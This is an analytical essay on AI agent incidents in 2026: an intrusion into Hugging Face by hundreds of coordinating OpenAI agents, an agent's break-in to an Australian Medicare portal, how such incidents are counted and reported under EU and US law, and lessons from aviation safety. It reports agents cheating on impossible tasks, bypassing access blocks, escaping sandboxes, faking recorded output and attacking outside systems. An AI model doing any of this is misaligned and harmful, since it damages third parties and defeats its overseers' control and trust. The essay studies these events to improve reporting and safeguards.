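OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Yet many agents on the board had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had the information they needed to stop. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress blamed the impossible tasks and agents that bypassed the constraints "instead of gracefully failing".

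In ImpossibleBench, giving GPT-5 the option to flag a task for a human cut its cheating by about five-sixths, which suggests a remedy. OpenAI's plan of action concentrates on isolation, monitoring, training and incident response. It includes training models to be more honest about possible failures, but no explicit way for an agent to report that a task cannot be done.

The option to report that a task is impossible has to be worth using. Suppose a solution earns one point, a correct report that a task is impossible earns 0.1, and an agent cares only about points. The agent should stop if cheating has a 1% chance of earning credit, but cheat if the chance is 30%. Raising the reward for stopping to 0.4 would change that, but the agent would then also give up on possible tasks that it had a 30% chance of solving. A tester could reduce this problem by including some tasks known to be impossible,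 to learn which agents report accurately. Real agents don't care only about points, but the example shows why an option to stop works better when cheating seldom succeeds.

The option would probably not have prevented the intrusion by itself. If it had reduced participation by the same proportion as in ImpossibleBench, the number of agents would have fallen from 1,200 to 200, which is still four times the number that gathered in the first few hours. A single agent can start a message board, and agents that would not have started one may still join.

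### One record for 1,200 agents

Some crosswalks already include the intrusion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* maps it to a list of warning signs for loss of control. Two of the matches are unauthorised acquisition of resources and goal misgeneralisation, which means pursuing an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. Both would fit a single agent as well as a group, and the paper refers to "the agent" throughout its explanation of resource acquisition. Hugging Face's disclosure likewise described one "autonomous AI agent system", although the victim of an attack can see the actions but not how many agents were behind them.

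| What someone might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 |
| Models involved | 2 |
| Agents that took part in the intrusion | About 700 |
| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 |
| Actions that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 |
| Hugging Face servers on which agents ran commands | 41 |

Counting this event as one incident is defensible because the agents failed for largely the same reasons. Counting each agent would give it far more weight than all 14 single-agent rows in the audit combined, and would treat 1,200 closely related runs as separate pieces of evidence about how agents behave. But a record that lists only one incident omits the number of agents involved, which made the event unusual.

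The remedy is to keep one record and add the number of agents, as Bouke proposes, along with the models they ran on and how they communicated. In all seven of his multi-agent incidents, the agents improvised a channel that their environment was not supposed to provide, in one case a dormant public wiki. An editor who saw that pattern would look for shared places where agents can write. An editor who saw only seven unrelated break-ins would have no reason to.

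### Why the agents did not fail independently

The audit's formula for N agents assumes that they fail independently, but a rough check shows that this assumption fits the incident poorly. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and 700 joined the attack, at most 3.5% took part. A random group of 533 agents would then contain about 19 attackers, but the 533 agents on the board included more than 480.

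Selection explains part of that gap, since agents that reached the board were already stuck, persistent and looking for a way to cheat. But many of them switched to the attack within hours of seeing that it worked, and selection cannot explain that timing. Testing one agent alone, even many times, would not have shown this.

Failures can also be connected when agents never exchange a message. The intrusion and related incidents in the audit include several such connections.

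| Connection | Example | What might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | One agent posts Hugging Face access keys, and hundreds of others can use them | Separate storage for each agent, with no shared place to write |
| Leftover material | On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model reuse keys and code that earlier agents had left behind | Clearing shared systems after each run |
| A shared model | On 9 July, two agents independently take control of the machines that host their sandboxes | A second barrier that does not depend on the first |
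| Shared training | Training rewards agents that use improvised channels, and the model does the same in the tests | Checking for the habit before training continues |
| A shared supplier | Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reach real systems in tests built by one firm | Having someone else check the supplier's set-up |

Only the first two rows describe failures that spread from one agent to another. The other three are common-cause failures, and the shared supplier is the clearest case. Bouke lists one incident each for Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. In all three, the test had open internet access and its target coincided with a real system. The models did not communicate, and they came from competing companies, so using a variety of models would not have helped.

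Safeguards can share a weakness too. A UN scientific panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures of network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response in this one incident. Two safeguards that each stop nine failures in ten would together let through one in a hundred if they failed independently, but one in ten if they always failed together because an agent had taken over an internal service they both rely on. At OpenAI, the package service was both a gap in the agents' isolation and their means of reaching each other. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping safeguards that do not depend on one another. However, the CASE study found no product that fully covers controls for groups of agents, so a company that wants them may have to build them itself.

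### A hundred firms and one supplier

To see how this affects incident statistics, suppose a hundred firms each use an agent to handle bookings, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. In one version, each firm built its own agent, and the failures are independent. In the other, all the firms rent the same agent from one supplier, and it fails for all of them or none.

| | Separate systems | One shared supplier |
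|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per month | 1 | 1 |
| Expected failures per year | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of a month with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more firms fail in the same month | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same month | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |
| Chance of a whole year with no failures | About 1 in 170,000 | 89% |

The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a month whether the firms share a supplier or use separate systems, but all 100 can realistically fail at once only if they share a supplier. With separate systems, customers whose bookings have vanished can go to a competitor, and repair staff can deal with one firm at a time. If all 100 fail together, customers have no working competitor to go to, and every firm is waiting for the same supplier.

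An average count of failures therefore cannot distinguish the two versions. In principle the month-to-month pattern could, since one version produces a few failures regularly and the other produces rare disasters separated by long periods without failures. But the disaster comes on average once in 100 months, so even after five years there is a 55% chance that it has not happened. Someone reading the list before it happens would probably conclude that the shared supplier was safer.

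A mixture of separate and shared failures is more realistic and even harder to detect. If each of the 100 firms has a 0.9% monthly chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 0.1% monthly chance that the supplier brings down all of them, the expected number of failures is still about one a month. Over ten years, there is an 89% chance that the supplier never fails. In that case, the list would hold about 108 failures instead of the 120 expected from fully separate systems. A difference of 12 could easily be chance, so a regulator would see an ordinary-looking record and have no warning of the shared risk.

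Grouping reports by event makes the problem worse. Over 100 months, separate systems produce about 100 failures and 100 records. The shared supplier also produces about 100 failures, but they all happen at once, so an editor would group them into one record. Counting records would make the shared supplier look a hundred times safer, although it caused about as many failures.

To find out which version applies, a regulator has to ask firms what they depend on, and can do so before anything fails. The answers would also make old incident records more useful, because the regulator could use a small failure at one firm to identify other firms with the same weakness.

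### Early warning or unusual accident

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats the intrusion as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one way people could lose control of AI. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Bouke writes that the panel called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine, but the panel describes such practices as options and makes no recommendations.

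In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for its brief, co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He argues that all three came together in a real system. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is neglected basic security, but it worries more that training can give agents goals of their own, which they pursue while concealing what they do. It also warns that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. The panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, which is an argument for pooling records.

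The crudest sceptical response is that the story was, as one reader told the newsletter Platformer, "basically a marketing pitch" for OpenAI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects this view. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and reported it to the police before either company knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI did not invent the breach. Platformer grants that a company might still benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from the newsletter Digital Spirits, argues that little about the hack was new.

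OpenAI's more substantial objection is that the intrusion was an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents all at once. It also says the agents lacked the safeguards it gives customers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents with OpenAI's standard instructions and software attacked outside systems less than one-hundredth as often.

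That large improvement is a good reason not to expect the same from an ordinary office assistant. But customers run agents far more often than a laboratory runs a test, and a hundredfold increase in runs would cancel the gain. The three conditions are also less of a coincidence than OpenAI suggests. The first two make the third more likely, because a persistent agent with an impossible task is the kind most likely to look for help.

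Later discoveries also suggest that the intrusion was not an outlier. According to The Straits Times, outside researchers have since linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and in the RubyGems software repository, and OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them.

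## An Australian government portal: what incident reports leave out

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and test runs for other organisations that its agents had affected. In August its staff found that an agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told the agency four weeks later, and the public learned two weeks after that. No AI law in force at the time clearly required a report.

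### The 83 days before the email

The agent was answering a practice question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it gives models in training a broad range of research questions, like those users might ask, and expects them to answer from published statistics. OpenAI did not intend to release the model, and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

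Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November show when most of the steps happened. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
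| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff at the agency find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness and alert the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 92 |
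| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

The AI Incident Database dates the event (Incident 1707) to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates come from the same country's calendar.

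OpenAI knew about the break-in for only the last 29 of those days. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened that period, but not the 54 days before it, when neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the agency's caught the intrusion. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed it.

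OpenAI sent its email to an address where Services Australia receives tips from the public about security weaknesses. The agency's web page, *Report a cyber security system risk*, states that it is not for reporting cyber-attacks. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" but explained that its model had used the weakness to read files. The agency's staff began by testing whether the weakness was real. A call to the country's cyber security centre would probably have saved several days.

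The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete. OpenAI's security team wrote in it that they had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but an agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to replace its credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

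### Four agencies with different defences

OpenAI's review found activity at four agencies. Comparing them helps to separate what the agents tried from what the websites let them do.

| Agency | What the agents did, by OpenAI's account | What the website allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files | The server carried out instructions sent through its public interface |
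| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Retrieved configuration details, logs and website metadata | A public mapping tool supplies credentials to any visitor's browser |
| Victorian Department of Health | Retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | An access key was exposed |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved apparently public statistics; tried to bypass access controls | The controls held |

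In terms of Bouke's model, the agents were willing to go out of scope in several places, and their chance of success depended on the website. The agencies therefore needed different controls. Services Australia had to repair a server, while the Victorian department had to withdraw a key. OpenAI might have helped more than one agency with a single control, such as a filter that lets an agent read web pages but blocks unusual requests. That filter would not have been easy to build, because the New South Wales agent used a public tool with the credentials that the tool hands out, and a filter could hardly tell that from ordinary browsing.

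The failed attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare's website were a near miss. If the agents had targeted only that site, an analyst whose definition of an incident requires realised harm would have recorded nothing, even though the attempts are evidence of how the agents behave.

Even the number of incidents is open to argument. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether repeated failures of the same kind count as one incident or several. The AI Incident Database gives the Medicare portal its own number. OpenAI's statement covers four agencies, and ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported another on 2 October. An editor could reasonably count anywhere from one to five incidents, or leave out the New South Wales and Victorian cases because it is unclear whether the information should have been private.

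### Testing the break-in against three laws

Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nothing OpenAI or the Australian government has described meets this definition. The portal held statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. If the agent had copied such records from a hospital in France, the breach of data protection law would probably have counted as a serious incident, which must be reported within 15 days.

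California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident." Three require actual harm: death or bodily injury, or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get past the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The Australian agent got past the blocks on somebody else's website, so it could fall under the fourth kind only if it had also deceived OpenAI, which nobody has alleged.

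New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, so the answer is the same.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| In force in August 2026 | Not yet for high-risk systems | Yes | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
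| Report required for the portal | No, because none of the listed harms occurred | Almost certainly not | No, even if it had been in force |

The EU deadlines in the table apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, so almost no one has to meet the deadlines yet.

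The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models do apply. They require developers to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the portal incident much better than anything in the Act's own definition of a serious incident. But the model was for internal use only, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a lawyer could argue that an agent operating on live websites is not exempt.

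The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and broken into other systems.

The state laws may not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which was far more serious. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the definition these laws share, which Illinois also uses in SB 315, and find it uncertain whether the intrusion meets each condition. They wrote in July, before Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had faked some of their recorded output. Their finding makes deception easier to prove, but it remains hard to show that an event with limited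 financial loss and no injuries increased the risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the laws make the duty to report depend on whether a model deceived its developer or how dangerous an event was, which an official often cannot tell without the information a report would contain. The laws also require little more than a date and a brief summary. A report under SB 53 would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, although Services Australia was the organisation that most needed to know.

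The voluntary American practices for "control incidents" would probably cover the portal, but they came out only in October and oblige nobody.

### The details that decide which control to record

Manifold Security's ledger shows how little companies usually disclose. Only 24% of its 59 incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version, IT Brew reports. The Australian case took 97 days, longer than the ledger's median delay of 70. Manifold sells security products for AI agents, so it gains if customers worry about what suppliers keep from them. The root-cause figure also depends on what Manifold counts as a "full" account, but the model-version figure, which is lower, is simpler to judge.

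Outsiders need to know which model version was involved in each incident to spot shared causes. OpenAI describes the model in the Medicare case as experimental and internal-only, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same version visited all four agencies, or whether it was related to the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face three weeks later. If one version did all of it, OpenAI should look for a fault in that model's training, but if several did, the fault more likely lies in how OpenAI sets up its runs.

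Some other details bear more directly on the choice of control.

| Detail | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions, word for word | Whether it ignored a ban on non-public data or never received one |
| Whether published statistics could answer the question | Whether the agent needed a way to report an impossible task |
| What its tools let it send to outside websites | Whether narrow permissions were absent or failed |
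| The number of attempts that websites blocked | Whether the agent was unusually reckless or the portal unusually weak |
| Whether a monitor covered the run, and who saw its alerts | Whether to install monitoring or repair the response to it |
| Who told the affected organisation, when and how | Whether a duty to notify was missing or somebody neglected it |

OpenAI explained that its models should use published statistics, but that expectation may not have been in the agent's instructions. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, the agent bypassed "repeated access blocks", which could mean anything from a login page to a limit on the number of requests. Of these two, only the login page would count as a permission control. The summary also includes OpenAI's notification to the government but not how long it took, so a coder who read only the summary would mark the duty to notify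 as present.

The logs discussed in the PocketOS case would supply most of these details. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine points out that a written policy of narrow permissions does not prove that the agent had narrow permissions when it acted. A crosswalk based on companies' policies would therefore overstate how many controls were present.

#### A template for reports

Sidhu and colleagues trace the missing information to gaps at every stage, not only in definitions. On monitoring, they find no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. They also cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. The European Commission's draft report form has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define the term. For the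 Medicare portal, the end date could be 19 June, when the agent's visit ended, or the day in September when the agency repaired the server.

They propose a form that a company would submit to an outside body, which would assign the case a number. The initial report, follow-ups and final report would share that number, and the reporter would mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. OpenAI, which made contradictory statements about credentials, could have used such a form to send a first notice on 12 August with that point marked "unknown" and correct it later. Services Australia would then have known that the question was open.

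The form is weaker on the details that matter most for choosing controls. Asterisks mark some fields, apparently the compulsory ones, including the model's name and version, the types of harm and the suspected causes. The fields for the system's safeguards and for its level of autonomy and connected tools have no asterisk and take free text. A busy company would probably leave them blank or write a sentence that can't be compared with other reports. The list of harm types has no entry for unauthorised access, so OpenAI would have had to tick "other". The timeline also has no field for when the affected organisation was told.

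These faults are easy to fix. The form could ask reporters to mark each control on a short list as absent, present but failed, present and worked, or unknown, and every report would then supply a row of a crosswalk between incidents and controls. The list would fit better in the follow-up report, because Sidhu and colleagues want initial reports to ask only for what a reporter can reasonably provide.

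### Should companies have to report near misses?

Much of the argument for compulsory reporting comes from what companies do without it. On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unwanted behaviour, none of them about the Australian case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists the targets as six business days for cases ready to publish, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and no fixed time for complex ones. Cases that affect outsiders go into the last group, so the incidents that matter most to other people have no deadline. OpenAI has a reasonable security argument for delaying publication, but it does not apply to telling the victim privately.

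Voluntary schemes also put open companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that discloses more attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A compulsory minimum would remove part of that disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and security failures, whether or not anyone came to harm. Dixon and Frase, researchers at Georgetown University whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, go further and call for reports of every incident and near miss, however minor.

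That would produce many reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases this autumn, mostly from their own safety tests. If a regulator received 20,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each, it would need 12 or 13 reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. That is affordable, but an hour is very little for a case like the Australian one, where the government's correspondence alone runs to almost 100 pages.

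Companies could instead send full reports of out-of-scope effects on real outsiders and only periodic counts of near misses. A useful count would give the number of runs with internet access, the number of attempts to go out of scope, and how many of those succeeded, so that regulators could calculate a rate. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports and would let companies anonymise and combine them. This would lose little information from counts, but it would remove the details a crosswalk needs from reports of individual incidents.

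Privacy is a serious objection when the agent works for a member of the public, because a full log may contain medical questions or private correspondence. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be identified even after a company has removed their names. The objection is much weaker for internal training runs, where the company sets the questions itself. Most of the serious break-ins of 2026 also took place in internal runs or tests, so a law could start with those.

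Liability is harder to deal with. A company that reports promptly may be creating evidence against itself, and the Australian government has sought urgent advice on whether the break-in involved an offence. One answer is to restrict the use of a report against the company that made it, as aviation does with some voluntary reports, while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. This would disappoint people who want reports to be used to punish companies, but without some protection, lawyers are likely to remove the explanation of the cause. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on security flaws in AI, notes that companies do not always accept that a flaw is theirs, and proposes that an independent third party oversee reporting.

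A public report could also help attackers by revealing a weakness before its owner has repaired it. In Australia the timing was acceptable in this respect, because the agency had confirmed the weakness and begun repairs more than a week before the public announcement. This risk justifies delaying the public version of a report, but not the version sent to the affected organisation or to a regulator that can keep it confidential.

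If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Australian case because it chose to review what it described as billions of runs, and it then received worldwide criticism for the result. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them. Companies should therefore have to monitor their agents as well as report incidents, perhaps with a maximum time for detecting that an agent has entered an outside system. That time limit would have addressed the longest part of the Australian delay.

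Most current initiatives rely on goodwill. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, under which participating companies would have to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Australian government, by contrast, plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

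## After the incident: AI responses compared with aviation safety

A good incident report can identify the safeguard that was missing when an agent failed. Checking whether the safeguard a company adds afterwards works requires a follow-up months or years later. Researchers have begun to collect organisations' responses to AI incidents, but mostly haven't checked whether they worked. Since the late 1990s, US airlines and their regulator have tried to check whether their own responses to safety problems work.

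### Responses in the news

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,705 news articles from the OECD's Monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the actions that each article described people taking in response, and found at least one in 6,893 articles (71%). The model then gave each of these articles up to five labels, for a total of 23,994, or about 3.5 per article.

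The labels started with the 23 subcategories of MIT's mitigation taxonomy, which comes from policy documents rather than real events. Many of the responses did not fit any of these, so Popchanovska and colleagues added nine subcategories. Two, incident investigation and training or support for people, went into MIT's existing categories. The other seven make up four new categories.

| New category | What it covers | Example |
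|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Withdrawing a system or feature, or limiting where people may use it | Air Canada suspends its customer chatbot |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, court orders, government investigations and fines | Two lawyers pay $5,000 for citing cases that a chatbot invented |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, sanctions, and bans on buying or selling a product | Air Canada owes a refund of $482 |
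| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, or denying that any harm occurred | A company refuses to remove content and insists that it obeyed the law |

The original 23 subcategories account for 14,365 labels (60%) and the nine new ones for 9,629 (40%). Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion (9,629 divided by 14,365). The new subcategories average about 1,070 labels each, compared with about 625 for the original ones, so the responses that MIT's source documents left out are among the most common in practice.

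That is partly because the policy documents propose ways to prevent harm, while lawsuits and refunds come after it. Denial is hardly a safeguard, and Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a way of limiting liability rather than correcting the harm. Legal action, whether by a company or against it, ranks near the top of these counts, so they are a poor guide for choosing controls.

Despite the paper's title, the labels record only which responses people tried, without assessing whether they worked. In one example, about disturbing videos in YouTube's app for children, the model extracted nine actions from a newspaper article, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and a promise that thousands of people would check content around the clock. The article's headline was "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos", so the nine responses had not solved the problem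 by the time it was written. Finding out whether any of them helped later would require comparing the number of disturbing videos per hour watched before and after the responses.

The data also covers every kind of AI, including video recommendations and chatbots that take no actions, so the 40% is weak evidence about agents. The labels would also fit some agent incidents poorly. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions probably belongs under restrictions on a system, but OpenAI's apology to Australia has no label of its own.

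The counts have other weaknesses. The researchers labelled articles rather than incidents, so a widely reported incident contributes more labels than an obscure one. They also processed the three repositories separately, so an event listed in all of them can be counted three times. They read 300 random texts and adjusted the model's instructions until they were satisfied, but give no accuracy figure. Changing the instructions moved the share of each category by only 1% to 3%, which shows that the model is consistent but not that it is accurate. Saeri and colleagues also tried language models when they built the original taxonomy, but did the extraction by hand because the models sometimes invented, merged or left out measures.

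*What Comes After Harm?*, an earlier study by Xiao, Zou and colleagues, gives a better idea of how often a response includes action rather than just words. They coded all 1,060 complete AIAAIC entries from before December 2024, counting each incident once.

| Response | Share of 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| The organisation responsible communicated publicly | 51% |
| Any form of remedy for those harmed | 25% |
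| Any reform intended to prevent a repeat | 20% |
| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| End of the product or feature | 4% |

Four in five incidents here led to no reported reform, although the earlier figure of three and a half labels per article had suggested energetic responses. The true share of incidents that led to reform is probably higher than reported, since companies often fix things without telling journalists. The coding is also less reliable for rare responses. The model that did most of it agreed with human coders 87% of the time, which is good enough for a response found in half of the incidents but rather poor for one found in 4%.

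### What executives told IBM

Surveys can capture private responses to incidents that newspapers miss. According to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. So 32% of the whole sample had an escalated incident and changed their policy or framework, while 48% had an escalated incident and made no such change. In September 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

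"Incident" here includes agent failures, data exposure, bad decisions driven by AI and security breaches. Only 35% of the executives said their organisation was running agents in production, so even if all of those organisations had an incident, at least 45 of the 80 percentage points must come from organisations without agents in production. The survey therefore gives no rate of agent incidents. It also doesn't show how many incidents each organisation had or how serious they were.

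The 40% is just as hard to interpret. Market Business News points out that an organisation may have responded with training or a software change without changing its policy. Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion this way, which probably did more good than a new policy document would have. A changed policy also does not necessarily make a system safer. Even the 80% could be partly good news, because a board that hears about incidents is better placed to act.

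IBM sells AI technology and consulting, so it benefits when executives believe that their governance is falling behind. That interest probably influenced the choice of questions and certainly influenced the headline, though it does not make the answers false. When asked what they would need by 2027 to manage agents that act without approval at each step, 30% of the executives chose real-time monitoring and records of what agents do, and 29% chose the ability to halt agents across the organisation. Another option, legal or contractual terms on the liability of AI suppliers, was chosen by 33%. Such terms would help them recover money after an incident but would not make one less likely.

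A separate survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, published in June (IBM, 2026), comes closer to testing whether controls work. The executives reported an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the previous year, counting anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. Organisations that build control into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents, and deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance.

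If both figures compare the same two groups, the first group had 0.75 / 16, or about 5%, as many incidents per agent. That would be a surprisingly large effect for any safeguard, so the figure more likely reflects differences between the organisations. Those with 16 times as many agents may use them for small, routine jobs, or may notice fewer of their mistakes because fewer people are watching. IBM did not decide which organisations had the controls, so its survey cannot separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the kind of firm that adopts them.

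### How US airlines chose their safety measures

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish incident analysis that reconstructs the causes of a single event from analysis that looks for patterns across many. They say both are at an early stage in AI safety. US commercial aviation has combined the two since 1997 and set a target for the work.

Two crashes in 1996, of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800, killed 340 people. The government set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore that August. Matthews (2007) writes in *A Stellar CAST* that the commission set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) formed the same year to meet it. Its members include Boeing, Airbus, airline associations, the pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation.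 Slides on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describe CAST's commitments as voluntary and its decisions as made by consensus.

CAST divided the work between analysis teams and implementation teams. *Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA, lists this division among the main changes of those years. Each analysis team took one kind of accident at a time. An important one was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. The team read the investigators' reports, wrote out each accident as a sequence of events, listed the problem at each point and proposed measures against it. The method closely resembles the chain of links in the PocketOS case, except that CAST's teams applied it to a whole set of accidents and then scored the proposed measures.

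They gave each measure three scores from 0 to 6. Power was how likely the measure was to have prevented the accident if it had worked as intended. Confidence was how sure the team was that it would work that way in practice. Applicability was how far the problem would matter in future flying. The overall score was:

effectiveness = power × (confidence / 6) × (applicability / 6)

Here is how it might look for three of the PocketOS controls, with invented scores.

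| Control | Power | Confidence | Applicability | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limited to changes in web domains | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A person approves every destructive command | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| A 48-hour delay on deletion | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |

Human approval gets a low score for confidence because people approve requests without reading them. If a company found that its staff did read them and raised the score to 5, approval would come first with 4.2. The table is useful because it shows how the ranking depends on scores like this one. The what-if test used earlier for PocketOS measures only power, and none of the AI crosswalks described so far scores confidence or applicability. Applicability is probably harder to score for agents, because a team has to predict which of today's problems the next generation of agents will still have.

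An implementation team then judged whether each measure was practical, considering factors such as cost and regulation. The expected fall in risk depends on a measure's score, the share of total risk the accidents represent, and how many airlines will adopt the measure. If terrain accidents make up 40% of the risk, a warning device prevents half of them, and airlines fit it to 80% of their aircraft, the total should fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%. A second measure against the same accidents can only reduce the risk that remains after the first, so adding the two expected reductions together would overstate the total.

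CAST's measures are voluntary, but according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the regulator expects airlines to assess the risks that CAST identifies, and its inspectors check whether they have. An airline that has not may face closer surveillance. No inspector checks how the executives in IBM's survey responded to an incident.

### How much credit for the 83%

According to the FAA, the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, or about 16% a year. CAST's next goal, to halve the risk between 2010 and 2025, required a fall of only about 4.5% a year, which is reasonable because the easier gains come first.

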